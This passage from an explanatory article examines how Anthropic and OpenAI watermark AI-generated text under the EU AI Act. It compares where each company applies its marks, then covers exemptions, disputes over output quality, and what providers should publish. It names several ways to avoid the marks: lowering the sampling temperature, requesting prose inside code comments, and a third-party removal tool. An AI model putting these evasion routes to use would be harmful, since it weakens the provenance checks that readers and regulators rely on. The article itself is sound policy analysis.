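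A 200-token minimum avoids the hardest cases but doesn't guarantee detection, as OpenAI's own figures for passages of that length show.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can rely on the model's watermark, but it must still show that its product complies. William Fry, an Irish law firm, concludes that such companies need warranties and evidence from the model's provider that the marking is present and persistent.

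### Where Anthropic and OpenAI apply their marks

The two companies responded very differently to the same law. OpenAI announced its plan on 5 October 2026. Its current coding tool is called Codex, the same name as the 2021 model whose paper introduced HumanEval.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default region | Worldwide | EU only |
| Chat and coding tools | Claude and Claude Code | Eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex |
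| API | On for all supported models | Off unless the customer turns it on, for selected models |
| Cloud partners | On for nearly all supported models | In preparation when announced |
| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

#### Apply it everywhere

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Broad marking leaves users few gaps to exploit but also covers text that the law exempts. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that a mark applied at the model level applies equally to a full draft and a corrected comma.

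Anthropic answers that a lightly corrected text is mostly the user's own words, so the watermark affects little of it. That is a good answer for grammar correction but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, although the Commission's guidelines list them among the exempt changes.

Anthropic's watermark coverage also depends on sampling settings. An earlier version of its list showed no text watermark for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and included a warning about non-default settings only for Sonnet 4.6. By early December, Anthropic had added watermarks to those four models and to Opus 3, and had extended the warning to all five. A developer who lowers the temperature of any of these six models to get more consistent code may remove the watermark without knowing it.

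#### Exempt some tasks or channels

Exempting code from watermarking may exempt the code that people most want to trace, such as malware, a student's assignment or a patch that hides a flaw in an open-source project. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since watermarks on code are weak and anyone who wants to hide the code's origin can rewrite it. A provider's logs would often be more useful to an investigator, because they can also show which account requested the code.

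Exemptions also let people avoid a watermark by disguising one kind of output as another. If the software turns the watermark off inside code blocks, a user can request an essay as one long Python comment and paste it elsewhere. A rule based on channels can also exempt too much. If it exempts all tool calls, an email that an agent sends through one will be unmarked, even though a person will read it.

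Exempting individual fields would solve the email problem. The tool's schema shows that the address has to be exact and the body is free text, so the software can mark only the body. This works less well for a program, where no schema separates the names that can vary from those that must match.

Whether OpenAI watermarks text by default depends on the user's region. A ChatGPT user in New York gets text without a watermark, and posting it for readers in Paris doesn't add one. This spares most users any side effects of watermarking, but a European reader who finds no watermark learns very little about where the text came from.

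#### Let customers choose

API customers know their tasks better than the provider does. A company could turn OpenAI's watermark on for its chatbot and leave it off for requests that fill in database records. But the watermark mostly benefits other people, so customers have little reason to turn it on unless the law requires it, and someone running a network of fake news sites will leave it off.

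Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI presents the watermarking option as a way for customers to meet their own transparency requirements. A customer with a product in the EU can therefore break the law by accepting the default.

#### Use a design that fades

SynthID-Text and textGrain weaken as the next token becomes more predictable, so they need no list of exempt tasks. Their main failure is hard to notice because a provider can truthfully call its code watermarked even if the detector would miss most of it. A customer who relies on that description has less protection than they think.

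Most services would probably do best with a combination of measures. A distortion-free watermark can cover everything people read and skip the fields in tool calls and records that must be exact. For code, a signed record in the project's history would be more useful than a watermark alone.

### The dispute over quality

Goedecke argued against text watermarks a month before the EU rules took effect. He said that images contain noise the eye can't see but text has almost none, so any change made for a watermark will compromise the output.

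The argument intensified in August, when Anthropic announced its plans to watermark Claude's text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to a hidden signal in the choice of words and disputed Anthropic's description of the mark as "imperceptible". Some users cancelled their subscriptions. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes complaints from small businesses and online communities that the marking goes further than the law requires. It also reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. If such a tool works by replacing words, it could damage a quotation or variable name that the watermark had left unchanged.

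Erz (2026) argued in *On AI Text Watermarking* that many critics were wrong about the effects of watermarking or about the purpose of the law. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. An earlier study for the European Commission (2026) had found that the marking methods it examined "do not significantly lower the text quality".

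Part of the disagreement was about which watermark Claude uses. Stan's article, published the day before Anthropic explained its method, described a green list, which splits words into two groups and nudges the model towards one of them. Fears about quality are well founded for green lists, at least on code. Claude's watermark instead changes the random draw that picks each word, so Claude's answers should be no worse on average.

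The experts are therefore probably right about prose. Their replies are less useful to a programmer, because Anthropic hasn't published pass rates for code with and without the watermark.

Other critics accept that quality may not suffer. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that people are right to be upset, "but for the wrong reasons". It objects to the law, which it considers a response to a threat that never really materialised, and expects the burden to fall most heavily on people who use AI properly. Better benchmark results would not answer that objection, which is about who bears the burden and whether the measure prevents enough harm to justify it.

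### Who should check a claim of "no impact"

EU law gives providers little reason to measure the damage watermarks do. None of the four legal requirements concerns output quality, so a provider could meet them all with a watermark that breaks programs. The Commission's study treated quality as an additional property.

Providers are best placed to run the test, since they have the keys and can switch the watermark off, but they have an interest in finding no effect. Outsiders, such as competitors and companies that sell security products, also have interests, but their findings still matter. For example, *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reported in September on research suggesting that a watermark can make a model less secure.

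Outsiders can run a fair test only if they can use the same model with and without the watermark. OpenAI's API allows this because customers can turn the watermark on and compare responses to the same prompts with it on and off. Anthropic's current models have no such switch. Changing the temperature on an older Claude model may remove the watermark, but it also changes how the model picks its words, so the comparison would mix the two effects.

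Publishing the method lets mathematicians check the design for weaknesses. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analysed textGrain in the same month that OpenAI released it, and OpenAI plans to make the technology open source. But mathematicians can't use a published design to find bugs in the software that serves customers. Access to a detector shows only whether a text carries the mark, not whether the text is damaged.

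Tests would be most convincing if independent testers could privately turn the watermark on and off, get outputs from several keys, and publish results without the provider's approval. Large customers should also test the watermark on their own tasks, because an average over everyone's prompts may hide a loss of quality on theirs.

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must both mark their text and give people who may encounter it a way to detect the mark. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers the public a text detector. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to many of these watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies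 with significant limitations". The Code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so users should not have to try each one in turn.

A provider that claims its watermark has no impact should publish at least the following:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Loss by task | Change in an exact score for code, quotation, records and tool calls, with a 95% interval and the result for the worst key |
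| Detection by task | Share of marked texts found at a stated false positive rate, at several lengths, before and after editing |
| Settings | Models, products and regions covered, any exempt fields, sampling settings that weaken the mark, and the date of each change |

Publishing the settings that remove a mark helps people who want to avoid it. But customers who have to comply with the law need the same information, and Anthropic already publishes it.

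Each company has so far released part of this information. Anthropic lists the models and settings but gives no figures for detection or quality. OpenAI has published benchmark results with and without its watermark, and detection rates for psychology passages. However, Rijo found that its documents didn't say which API models are covered or what makes ChatGPT and Codex text eligible. The text of OpenAI's announcement also gives no detection rates for mathematics, which is closer to code than psychology is.
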